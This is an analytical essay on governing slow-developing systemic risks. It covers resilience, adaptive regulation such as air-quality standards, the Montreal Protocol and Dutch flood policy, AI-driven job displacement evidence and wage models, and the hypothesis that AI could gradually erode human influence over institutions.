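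Transformation is the most ambitious form. IRGC adopts the systems analyst Donella Meadows's ranking of twelve kinds of places to intervene in a system. Taxes and technical standards are easy to change but usually have the least effect, while changing the system's goals can have a very large effect but meets the most resistance. A coastal government can raise the tax on seafront hotels within a year, but giving up the goal of defending every town is much harder and may become possible only after a storm has destroyed one. IRGC calls these moments windows of opportunity and advises organisations to prepare for them. It also suggests starting with small experiments while the larger system stays stable, so that failures do little damage.

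Preparing for disruption means planning for emergencies and recovery without necessarily changing the system beforehand. According to IRGC, the failures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 led to better plans for electricity, water and other essential services. IRGC says these plans were "fully effective" when hurricanes Harvey and Irma struck in 2017, but that is an exaggeration. Preparation probably saved many lives in both storms, but Harvey still caused about 125 billion dollars of damage, mostly in Texas, and twelve residents of one Florida nursing home died after Irma cut the power to its air conditioning.

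### Resilience and its critics

IRGC distinguishes three kinds of resilience in companies. *Structural* resilience comes from backups, variety and separable parts, and helps a company withstand a shock and recover. *Integrative* resilience comes from understanding how the company depends on others and from having their trust. *Transformative* resilience is the ability to become a different kind of company when the conditions for survival have changed.

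Its best example is Walmart, the American retailer, which brought food and water to the worst-hit parts of New Orleans after Katrina much faster than the federal emergency agency did. Walmart's permanent emergency unit of six to ten staff could grow to 60, and 50 people were at work two days before the storm arrived. The company shipped 2,500 truckloads of goods in three weeks. Local managers could act without asking permission. One who had lost contact with headquarters drove a bulldozer through a ruined store and gave residents whatever the water had not damaged.

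Walmart's response offers little guidance on slow risks, impressive as it was. Hurricanes are familiar on the Gulf coast, and afterwards the company could go back to selling the same goods in the same places. A shop whose customers are permanently leaving the coast needs transformative resilience, since standby trucks would only keep it open longer in the wrong place.

Companies often have to choose between efficiency and resilience, although IRGC also uses Walmart to argue that a company can have both. The choice can be illustrated by a town that draws its water from a single well. If the well has a 2 per cent chance each year of turning salty, at a cost of 50 million euros, the average yearly loss is 1 million. With a second well that fails independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04 per cent, and the average loss falls to 20,000 euros. The second well therefore saves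 an average of 980,000 euros a year, which barely justifies it if it costs 900,000. But a backup helps little if it shares the weakness of the original. If both wells draw on the same groundwater, they will turn salty together and the second is nearly worthless.

Even a worthwhile backup is hard to keep. A water company without a second well has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without trouble. If it does, it will have saved 9 million euros, and its managers will look better than those of a more careful company. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* observes that unused resilience tends to fade because short-term efficiency takes priority. IRGC adds that a company's resilience is difficult to measure before a shock. A finance ministry therefore can't easily check what its spending on resilience has bought, and if it cuts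 that spending, it sees no harm until the shock comes. Regulators can partly address this by requiring every company to keep the same reserves, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones.

A more basic objection is that resilience can become an excuse for not addressing the causes of a risk. A government that builds storm shelters can look responsible while it keeps approving hotels on the beach. Preparing for routine problems may even make slow-developing ones worse. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, research in Nepal and Spain found that rice farming had become vulnerable to long-term changes because of a narrow focus on coping with fairly predictable fluctuations.

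*Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021), an article in a New Zealand policy journal, proposes preventing expected harms through timely analysis and action, and reducing unexpected ones through resilience, good decision-making and adaptive responses. This division is sensible, but it conflicts with IRGC's claim that resilient structures are the best and often the only way to cope with slow-developing catastrophic risks. The losses of the Aral Sea's fishery and the northern cod were expected harms with known causes. Resilience would have reduced the harm to fishing towns, but less irrigation around the Aral Sea or a smaller cod quota would have been better.

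Resilience is not always desirable either. The cotton economy around the Aral Sea has outlasted the Soviet Union, the fishery and most of the lake. It is highly resilient by any neutral definition, and this resilience is the problem. IRGC recognises that people should strengthen the resilience of systems in desirable states, but they must still settle which states are desirable, and cotton farmers and fishers will not agree.

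### Rules that expect to change

Knowledge about a slow risk keeps changing, so a rule that suits today's evidence may be wrong in ten years. IRGC recommends *planned adaptive governance*, in which people design rules from the start for review and revision. The review then happens without anyone having to put the rule back on the agenda, as they would with an ordinary law.

IRGC wants three things in place beforehand: a plan for the review, monitoring of how the rule performs, and funding for research that informs the review and is independently checked for quality. It says organisations still rarely combine all three. The plan also has to specify who makes the revision, since the review changes nothing if nobody has to act on it. Legislators can write these provisions into a binding law, or companies can put them into a voluntary code of conduct, which is easier to revise but also easier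 to ignore.

American air-quality standards, one of IRGC's examples, have the longest record. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required national limits on common pollutants, and in 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science and the limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The system has worked as intended for fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs. The agency set a yearly average limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1997, then lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024 as evidence of harm at low levels accumulated.

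But the agency has often missed its deadlines, and states and health groups have had to sue to get reviews finished. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter. Six reviews were due in that time. Reviews can also serve people who want weaker rules. In November 2025, under a new administration, the agency asked a federal court to cancel the limit of 9 micrograms. A fixed review date guarantees at most that people will look at the evidence again.

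The Montreal Protocol has a better record, although IRGC cites it only as an example of cooperation. The treaty requires its members to assess their controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. The 1987 text only required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Insisting on a complete ban in 1987 might have left the negotiators with no treaty, but the ozone layer would have continued to thin if they had made the cut of one half permanent.

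The Netherlands, another of IRGC's examples, uses similar methods against flooding. The country built huge barriers in response to a 1953 storm that killed more than 1,800 people there, but its present Delta Programme is designed to act before a disaster. Under a law in force since 2012, a Delta Commissioner proposes measures to the government every year, a dedicated fund pays for them, and the government reviews the main strategies every six years. Since 2017, the official standard has been that by 2050 nobody living behind a dyke should face a yearly risk of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000.

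In 2011, Dutch inspections found that about a third of the main flood defences did not meet the standards then in force, which gave the government a list of what to repair. It is much harder to know whether the programme has made people safer. The defences are meant to withstand storms that may come once in thousands of years, so a decade without a flood is almost no evidence. The sensible test is whether reviews change decisions, as one did in England. The 2012 plan for the Thames estuary included raising the river defences in central London by 2065, but the 2023 version moved the date to 2050 after a review of the evidence on sea-level rise.

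IRGC concedes that planned adaptive governance creates more uncertainty for those who make long-term decisions, such as companies that invest in expensive equipment and legislators who cannot keep rewriting laws. Suppose a power company buys a filter for 300 million euros that should last 30 years. If a stricter emissions limit makes it useless after ten, the company loses 200 million euros' worth of use. Knowing this, the company may put off buying any filter until the next review and continue to pollute the air in the meantime.

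Rules without planned reviews are still uncertain, because a disaster or an election can overturn them at any time. A company that knows when the next review is due and what evidence will count can plan for it, perhaps by paying a little more for a filter it can upgrade. The same reasoning applies to public works. Suppose a sea wall costs 100 million euros, and replacing it with a higher one later would cost another 80 million. With wider foundations, the wall costs 110 million, but raising it later costs only 20 million. The extra 10 million saves 60 million if the sea rises enough to require a higher wall, so, ignoring interest, it is worth spending if the chance of that exceeds one in six.

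Rules built for revision work best for decisions that people can take in stages. Building a nuclear power station or moving a family inland is all-or-nothing. For such choices, frequent reviews may do more harm than good, and it may be better to promise that existing projects can follow the old rules for a fixed period.

### Who can act

Much of this depends on people with the power to carry it out, and IRGC's navigator has very little power. IRGC admits that navigators cannot decide how to balance short-term against long-term goals, which remains the job of the "captains". It also mentions the cynical possibility that leaders will underinvest because they expect to be gone before the trouble starts. That is the main obstacle to managing many slow risks. A navigator would probably not have saved the northern cod, since the government had already overruled its own scientists.

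A navigator can be useful without the power to give orders, but those in charge must not be able to simply ignore it. The Dutch Delta Commissioner is the best model. The commissioner cannot give orders to ministers or local water authorities, but must by law make yearly proposals, which the government has to send to parliament with its response. The separate fund also makes it harder for a minister to spend flood money on something more popular. IRGC would have done better to recommend protections like these than another list of communication skills.

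IRGC expects that autocratic leaders, or companies with a clear hierarchy, may find it easier to act than democracies, which need broad deliberation. But their power also makes it easier to act badly. The Soviet government, for example, faced little opposition when it diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea.

Even a powerful navigator works for one organisation, but slow risks usually involve many. If each organisation protects only itself, the system as a whole may become less safe. A town that builds a sea wall can deprive a neighbouring town's beach of sand, so the neighbour loses land faster. A bank that sells assets to survive a crisis pushes down their price and weakens other banks. IRGC's first objective, helping an organisation understand its own position in a complex system, could lead to this kind of self-protection.

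IRGC recognised this problem. It advises organisations to develop strategies with others, share risks and tell lawmakers which regulations need reform, and it wants incentives for companies that make a whole supply chain safer. These are good suggestions, but they do not explain why a company would accept costs that mainly benefit its rivals. In IRGC's example of mangrove forests in Southeast Asia, shrimp farmers cleared the trees and earned the profits, while people along the coast lost protection from storms and suffered more in the 2004 tsunami. One analysis found that the social cost exceeded the private gain. A shrimp farmer could have followed all seven steps, understood this and still cleared the trees. Someone with authority over the whole coast had to stop the clearing or pay farmers not to do it.

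The guidelines are therefore most useful to an organisation already responsible for the whole system, such as a financial regulator or a national flood authority. A private company can use them to protect itself and, if it is large enough, to start negotiations with others.

### Conditions for governing networks of risks

In 2022, Fisher and Sandberg argued that most proposals for governing global catastrophic risks start from a favourite system of government and apply it to the world, when they should start from how the risks behave. They treated those risks as complex adaptive networks and derived five conditions that any effective system of governance must meet.

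| Condition | What it requires | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Accepting that certainty and full control are out of reach | People want certainty, so politicians claim too much control |
| Flexibility and speed | Deciding quickly when a network changes without warning | Institutions change more slowly than the risks |
| Integrated monitoring and action | Tracking a few key features and acting on the findings | A measure can lose its meaning once it becomes a target |
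| Cooperation and coordination | Joint action by individuals, groups and countries | The least willing party tends to set the limit |
| Resilience and preparedness | Investing before a change in recovery or adaptation | Leaders are hard to persuade in advance |

The conditions can conflict. For example, worldwide cooperation is slow, and acting quickly often means leaving somebody out. Fisher and Sandberg suggest concentrating on a few key decisions where rapid change is possible. They also discuss Ashby's law, the principle from the study of control systems that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system has ways of going wrong. That would make governing a global network hopelessly complicated, but simple rules sometimes suffice. Rice farmers in Bali have survived centuries of war and political upheaval by copying their most successful neighbours.

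Fisher and Sandberg then scored 14 proposals against the five conditions, and only three met them all. They found the most promising to be adaptive policies for "deep uncertainty", where experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The other two were a refinement of these policies called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and a method from supply-chain management that balances central control against letting order emerge by itself.

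Policy pathways are close to what a coastal government would do in IRGC's seventh step. Planners map possible sequences of actions and estimate when each action will stop meeting the goals, which is its "sell-by date". They commit only to the next few actions and decide in advance which measurements would make them switch to another path. A town might strengthen its dunes now, keep land free for a dyke, and choose between the dyke and retreat once the sea has risen by a set amount.

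The scores deserve some scepticism. Fisher and Sandberg credit policy pathways with cooperation because the method needs cooperation to work. A planning method can show governments when to act together, but it doesn't give them a reason to. Fisher and Sandberg also based the scores on their own reading of the proposals, not on a comparison of places that used them with places that did not.

Fisher and Sandberg know of no existing system of governance that meets all five conditions, and conclude that the world needs a totally new approach. They call strengthening existing global institutions "ill-conceived in principle and dangerous in practice". The ozone treaty makes that judgement hard to accept. Governments negotiated it through the United Nations, its members monitor the atmosphere and revise its limits, and nearly every country still takes part. CFCs were an unusually easy case, and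 the same kind of diplomacy has failed on climate change, but a totally new system would face the same costs of acting on climate change.

It is hard to tell how much IRGC's advice has changed what organisations do. The examples of planned adaptive governance in the 2018 guidelines, including the American air standards and the Dutch programme, are all older than the guidelines, so they may have shaped IRGC's advice but are not evidence that anyone followed it. IRGC's former leaders admitted that they could barely measure its influence beyond anecdotes. An article on PreventionWeb, the United Nations' website on disaster risk, argues that aid systems and risk governance are becoming more entrenched in dealing with one threat at a time, although tools for managing complex risks exist. If that is true, organisations are moving away from the kind of management IRGC recommended.

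## Does the loss of human work to AI fit the definition?

In its 2018 guidelines, IRGC used taxi drivers as an example of people facing a new systemic risk. It attributed the risk to ride-hailing platforms such as Uber, electric cars, cars connected to the road network, and automated driving. Many taxi companies failed to anticipate these changes, resisted them at first, and lost much of their business. IRGC thought drivers might recover by adopting the same apps. Its advice to support the losers of a transition covers drivers who cannot.

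IRGC's optimism is justified only for the platforms. Uber needs drivers, so a taxi driver can join it. Drivers can't adapt to self-driving cars within the trade, so they have to find other work. How dangerous AI is for workers therefore depends largely on whether there will be enough other work.

In New York, taxi drivers' losses were sudden as well as large. The city limited the number of taxis by requiring a licence called a medallion. As medallions became more valuable, lenders offered drivers larger loans, which let them bid prices up further. This amplifying feedback from credit raised the price of a medallion to more than a million dollars by 2014. Then ride-hailing reduced taxi drivers' takings, and by 2018 a medallion sold for less than 200,000 dollars. Many drivers owed far more than that, and several killed themselves. Ride-hailing increased the number of driving jobs, so anyone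 who had watched only that number would have missed the danger.

### A decline without layoffs

Nursimulu's definition first requires that a risk's growth be hard to see, at least for non-experts. Suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation, and 10 per cent of them retire or leave each year. If employers stop replacing them, 900 remain after one year, 810 after two and 590 after five, a fall of 41 per cent. If employers replace half of those who leave, the occupation still shrinks by 23 per cent over five years. This decline is hard to see because nobody is laid off, and the people whom employers would have hired never learn which jobs they missed.

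Layoff counts can't show such a decline. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), the investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers ordinarily lay off more than 1.5 million. The count also relies on companies' own explanations, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman considers the wave delayed and expects a "low-hire, low-fire" job market for another year.

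The loss is also hard to see in the headline statistics. HRD America, a trade publication, reported in December 2026 that US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, which is low by historical standards. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, after adding 165,000 in October by the first estimate, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by roughly 17,000 a month since April 2023, about a tenth of the 171,000 difference between the October and November job figures.

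That decline comes to about 700,000 jobs, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, take these figures from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present and got 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. They attribute the gap to hires that employers never made, not to layoffs.

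About 800,000 of the missing jobs, more than half of the gap, were expected but never created. Counting them as missing assumes that the old trend would have continued. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Weak business is a less likely cause because, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), finance, information and professional services kept growing while they lost jobs. These sectors account for over 40 per cent of American output.

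### What payroll records show

The effect is clearest among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 per cent of its November 2022 level instead of 110), up from a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025.

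Companies hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more. The gap appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4 per cent, against 6 per cent for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no displacement across the economy.

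It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Among firms with records since 2018, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points. After they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Graduate occupations may have declined for reasons unrelated to AI. But adjusting for the share of graduates may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Some differences between the occupations also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

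A Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), found a similar pattern by comparing firms instead of occupations. It used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 per cent further below trend than at firms that did not use AI. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and again resulted from less hiring. At the firms that used AI, employment was 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in others. However, firms choose whether to use AI, so a plan to stay small may explain both their use of AI and their lower employment.

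Bonin and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts. The plausible range ran from an 8 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise, so someone with only the accounts could not have told whether employment had changed. The decline also does not show up in Danish employment as a whole, because the shrinking firms employ too few people.

Other economists have looked for an effect and found none. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when many look for their first job. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for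 one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results can be true together. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a clinic is missing from programming payrolls but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the previous four years, so a decline that began in 2023 is partly included in their baseline. Their study is good evidence against a sudden shock to graduates in 2026 but weaker evidence against a gradual decline.

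AI displacement thus meets the first part of the definition, because people can't see how large the effect is. Even specialists with millions of payroll records still disagree about it. The case is unusual because newspapers write about the possibility constantly, so people don't overlook it as they did the health effects of leaded petrol.

### Wages that rise before they fall

The definition also requires that the risk may lead to a critical transition. A hiring freeze is not one, because the occupation grows again once employers resume hiring. The loss of work reaches a tipping point only if it causes further loss of work.

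The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how wages could rise for a long time and then collapse in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, work consists of tasks of varying complexity, and machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. The tasks complement each other, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so cheap output from the automated tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

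A simplified version is enough to show the pattern. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. Suppose that a machine does as much as a worker in any task it can do. For one particular strength of complementarity, and as long as people do only the tasks that machines cannot, output is

*Y* = 1/(*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*)

The wage equals what one more worker would add to output:

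*w* = (1 − *a*)²*Y*²/*L*²

With one worker and ten machines, this gives:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 95% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Up to about 70 per cent automation, workers gain because they can concentrate on the tasks that only people can do. Beyond that, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks, and the wage falls by nearly three quarters between 70 and 90 per cent. In the last row, workers also have to take tasks that machines can do, so they earn only as much as a machine produces. Wages rise until the fall begins, so people who judged automation by its results up to then would have every reason to continue.

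Investment can postpone the fall in wages. If the number of machines grows from 10 to 100 by the time automation reaches 90 per cent, the wage is about 30 instead of 1.2. Korinek and Suh conclude that wages may rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. If the complexity of what people can do has a limit, and machines reach it, wages collapse.

Even this collapse is not a tipping point in IRGC's sense, because the model has only one wage for any given level of automation and number of machines. If automation fell back from 90 to 80 per cent, the wage would recover. Low wages also discourage further automation, because a company saves less by replacing a low-paid worker. AI development itself may have amplifying feedback, as profits from automation pay for research that automates more work. That would speed up the change but would not by itself create a second regime.

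### Customers, taxes and training

When workers lose wages, they buy less, and companies that sell less need fewer workers. This loop would create the tipping point many people expect only if each round of lost wages were at least as large as the previous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who lose a dollar of wages spend 60 cents less, and companies that lose a dollar of sales cut wages by 50 cents. The first lost dollar then leads to another 30 cents of lost wages, then 9 cents, and so on. The rounds keep shrinking, so the total levels off at about $1.43, almost half as much again as the first loss.

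Owners also spend or invest some of what they save on wages, and a central bank can lower interest rates. American unemployment reached 10 per cent in 2009 and had fallen to 3.5 per cent by early 2020, so this loop did not trap the economy even after a severe recession. The loop could be more dangerous if interest rates were already near zero.

Taxes can produce a true threshold, at least in theory. Suppose a government relies on a payroll tax and needs revenue equal to 21 per cent of what all adults would earn if everyone worked. Each percentage point of tax makes workers more expensive than machines in a few more jobs. At a tax of 30 per cent, 70 per cent of adults work, which raises exactly the revenue needed. If AI then reduces demand for workers by 10 per cent at every tax rate, the government has to raise the tax to 37 per cent, and employment falls to 57 per cent. If demand falls by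 16 per cent instead, the necessary tax is 50 per cent and employment is only 42 per cent. If demand falls any further, no tax rate raises enough money, and increasing the tax above 50 per cent reduces revenue.

The example also has hysteresis. Once the tax has risen above 63 per cent, it keeps rising even if demand recovers to 90 per cent of its original level. But real employers probably react much less strongly to a payroll tax, and real governments have other taxes. Profits would be rising in such an economy, and a government that could tax them would escape the loop, so the threshold comes from the tax system rather than from automation.

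The loss of training takes effect more slowly. Harker (2026) argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that companies could afford to train juniors because the juniors did useful routine work in the meantime, and that AI has cut this subsidy. If AI does the routine work, a company may prefer to hire experts trained by its rivals, and if every company does so, there will eventually be too few experts.

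A shortage of experts normally corrects itself, because scarce experts are paid well, which makes training worthwhile again. Suppose a profession has shrunk from 1,000 experts to 200. If each expert trains one new expert every five years, and a fifth of the experts retire in each five-year period, there are 360 experts after five years, 648 after ten and more than 1,000 after fifteen. Fifteen years would be a dangerously long time for hospitals or power grids to be short of experts, but the profession recovers unless the last experts leave before anyone starts training successors.

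Companies could also respond to a shortage by buying better AI instead of training people. Fewer people would then learn the profession, which would worsen the shortage and give companies another reason to buy AI. This is the most plausible amplifying feedback of the four, and it would strengthen as AI improved at expert work. There is little sign of it so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentors.

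The best evidence that labour markets can have hysteresis predates modern AI. In 1986, the economists Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers applied the term to European unemployment, which rose during the shocks of the 1970s and stayed high. One explanation is that people who are out of work for a long time lose skills and contacts, so employers avoid them. A long hiring freeze could harm a generation of graduates in this way even if hiring later resumed. It would not necessarily harm the next generation, who could apply with fresh skills.

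Nobody has shown that any of these loops is strong enough to push an economy past a tipping point. Displacement still meets the second part of Nursimulu's definition, but only because that part covers risks that "may" lead to a transition. Even without a tipping point, governments that act late may find the damage hard to undo, because training and careers take decades.

### What would count as a catastrophe

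Nursimulu measures catastrophe in deaths or economic losses, and a collapse of wages might not register as an economic loss. In the wage model, output rises by half as the wage collapses, so national income would rise too. Setting aside any political influence that workers lose along with their wages, whether this is a catastrophe depends on whose losses count. IRGC's advice to support the losers is sensible for taxi drivers, whom the rest of society can easily afford to help. If most people lived on wages and lost them, that support would have to become their main source of income.

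Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. The men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the following year, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. If job losses from AI raised death rates this much for tens of millions of people, the number of early deaths would be catastrophic by any ordinary standard. But these men had held their jobs for years. A graduate who becomes a nurse because no office job is available probably faces a much smaller risk, so reduced hiring should be less deadly than layoffs.

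People who expect a severe break argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it can also learn the jobs that replace the old ones. A tractor could not do office work, so farm workers' children could become clerks. If AI can learn each new task sooner and more cheaply than people can, the economy may create plenty of new work that doesn't need people. Companies can also copy a trained AI system in moments, while a person needs years to retrain. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

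On this view, the calm of 2026 is not very reassuring. Companies with no urgent reason for layoffs can reduce staff gradually, but a recession would force them to cut costs quickly. They might then use AI to restore production and never rehire. The people they dismissed would be looking for work when few employers were hiring. A modest shock could therefore cause far more lasting unemployment than a similar shock did in earlier decades, just as a small push moves the ball out of a shallow cup.

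Those who expect adjustment can point to a long record of new kinds of work. David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Automation can also increase demand for the work people still do. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for a legal contract, and the price halves too. If customers buy twice as many contracts, lawyers keep all their jobs, but if customers buy only 50 per cent more, a quarter of the jobs disappear. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, therefore separate the effect of higher productivity on a whole firm from the change in each type of worker's tasks.

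In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) makes a cautious case that the labour market will adjust. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause unemployment that is as bad as in 2009–13 and lasts longer. He expects a series of disruptions over years and probably decades, some of them rapid and very unpleasant for the workers involved. He also asks what an economy with mass unemployment would do with all its new output. The question is fair, but one possible answer, based on the wage model, is that the owners of machines could consume or reinvest it.

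Some new jobs have already appeared. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) counts 1.3 million new roles, such as AI engineers and data annotators, and more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs. Others may have gone uncounted, because standard labour statistics can miss work created by new technologies (Brookings, *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*).

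Even successful adjustment would be hard on many people. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a study by the consultancy McKinsey, expect that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change jobs. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

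History gives reason to expect adjustment as long as people remain better or cheaper than AI at a large share of useful tasks. It is much less useful for predicting the effects of a technology that can do nearly all of them, because there has never been one. Both sides would expect weak hiring of juniors and low unemployment at this stage, and they disagree about what happens next, so the current figures can't settle the matter either.

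| What to observe | If a severe break is coming | If people are adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Age of affected workers | The gap spreads to people in their thirties and forties | The gap stays among the young or closes |
| Pay in exposed occupations | It falls even for experts | It holds or rises for people who work with AI |
| New kinds of work | AI soon does most of it | People fill most of the new jobs |
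| Workers' share of national income | It keeps falling while output grows | It stays roughly stable |
| Recovery from a recession | Output returns but jobs do not | Hiring recovers with sales |

The first two signs do not yet point to a break. Among 26–30-year-olds, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gap of about 5 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations, too small to distinguish from zero in their main sample. The American data show no effect on base pay, and the Danish data show none on wages. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the payroll figures, so researchers should notice fairly soon if the gap spreads to older workers.

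None of the first four signs would show whether the economy had passed a tipping point, because wages and employment can also fall steadily without one. To find out, economists would need to see what happens when the pressure to automate eases, for instance if AI became much more expensive or a country restricted its use. If companies started hiring people again at about the same level of automation at which they had stopped, the decline would have been reversible. If they did not, because the experts had retired or nobody had trained for the work, the labour market would have shown hysteresis.

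## Does the erosion of human agency fit the definition?

Employers listen to workers partly because workers can strike, and governments listen to citizens partly because citizens pay taxes. If AI does most of the work, people may lose influence as well as income. They may also become worse at judging for themselves if they leave more and more decisions to machines. Writers on AI call both changes a loss of human agency, but the first happens at the level of society and the second at the level of the individual.

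*Personal agency* is a person's capacity to understand a situation, judge it by their own values and act on that judgement. *Collective agency* is a population's influence over its institutions, such as companies, courts and parliaments. Either can exist without the other. A dissident in a police state may think clearly and act on their values but have no influence over the government. Voters in a democracy may copy their choices from a chatbot while parties still compete for their votes. Most of the evidence on AI is about personal agency, but the most alarming predictions are about the collective kind.

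### Institutions that stop needing people

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans gradually lose influence over society as AI replaces their participation in it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need human work and thought, so one that badly neglects people eventually stops functioning. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

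Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Companies therefore use people's work to make what people want. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that gave them a say in what companies produce. Companies also have a reason to let AI make decisions about investment and suppliers, because a company that waits for human approval will be slower than rivals that don't.

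A government's incentives could change in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 euros of its revenue come from taxes on wages. If it neglects schools and hospitals so badly that wages fall by a tenth, it loses 6 euros. Once only 6 of every 100 euros come from those taxes, it loses 60 cents for the same neglect. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders that automated forces might carry out. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass.

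Culture depends on people too. Ideas have spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea can survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human agency in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, then benefit from friendlier laws and attitudes. A remedy in one area can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but their income now comes from a government that no longer depends on them.

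Each step in the erosion of human agency can be an ordinary decision by a manager or a minister, and none requires an AI system that seeks power. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably in a growing economy that they no longer direct. In the worse one, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

The best historical evidence for the argument is that states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are often less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which shows that political institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. It doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed its citizens' taxes or work, because Norwegians still pay high taxes and run their country's institutions.

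### Collapse or drift

An existential risk is one that could kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could pose one. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event triggers an irreversible collapse.

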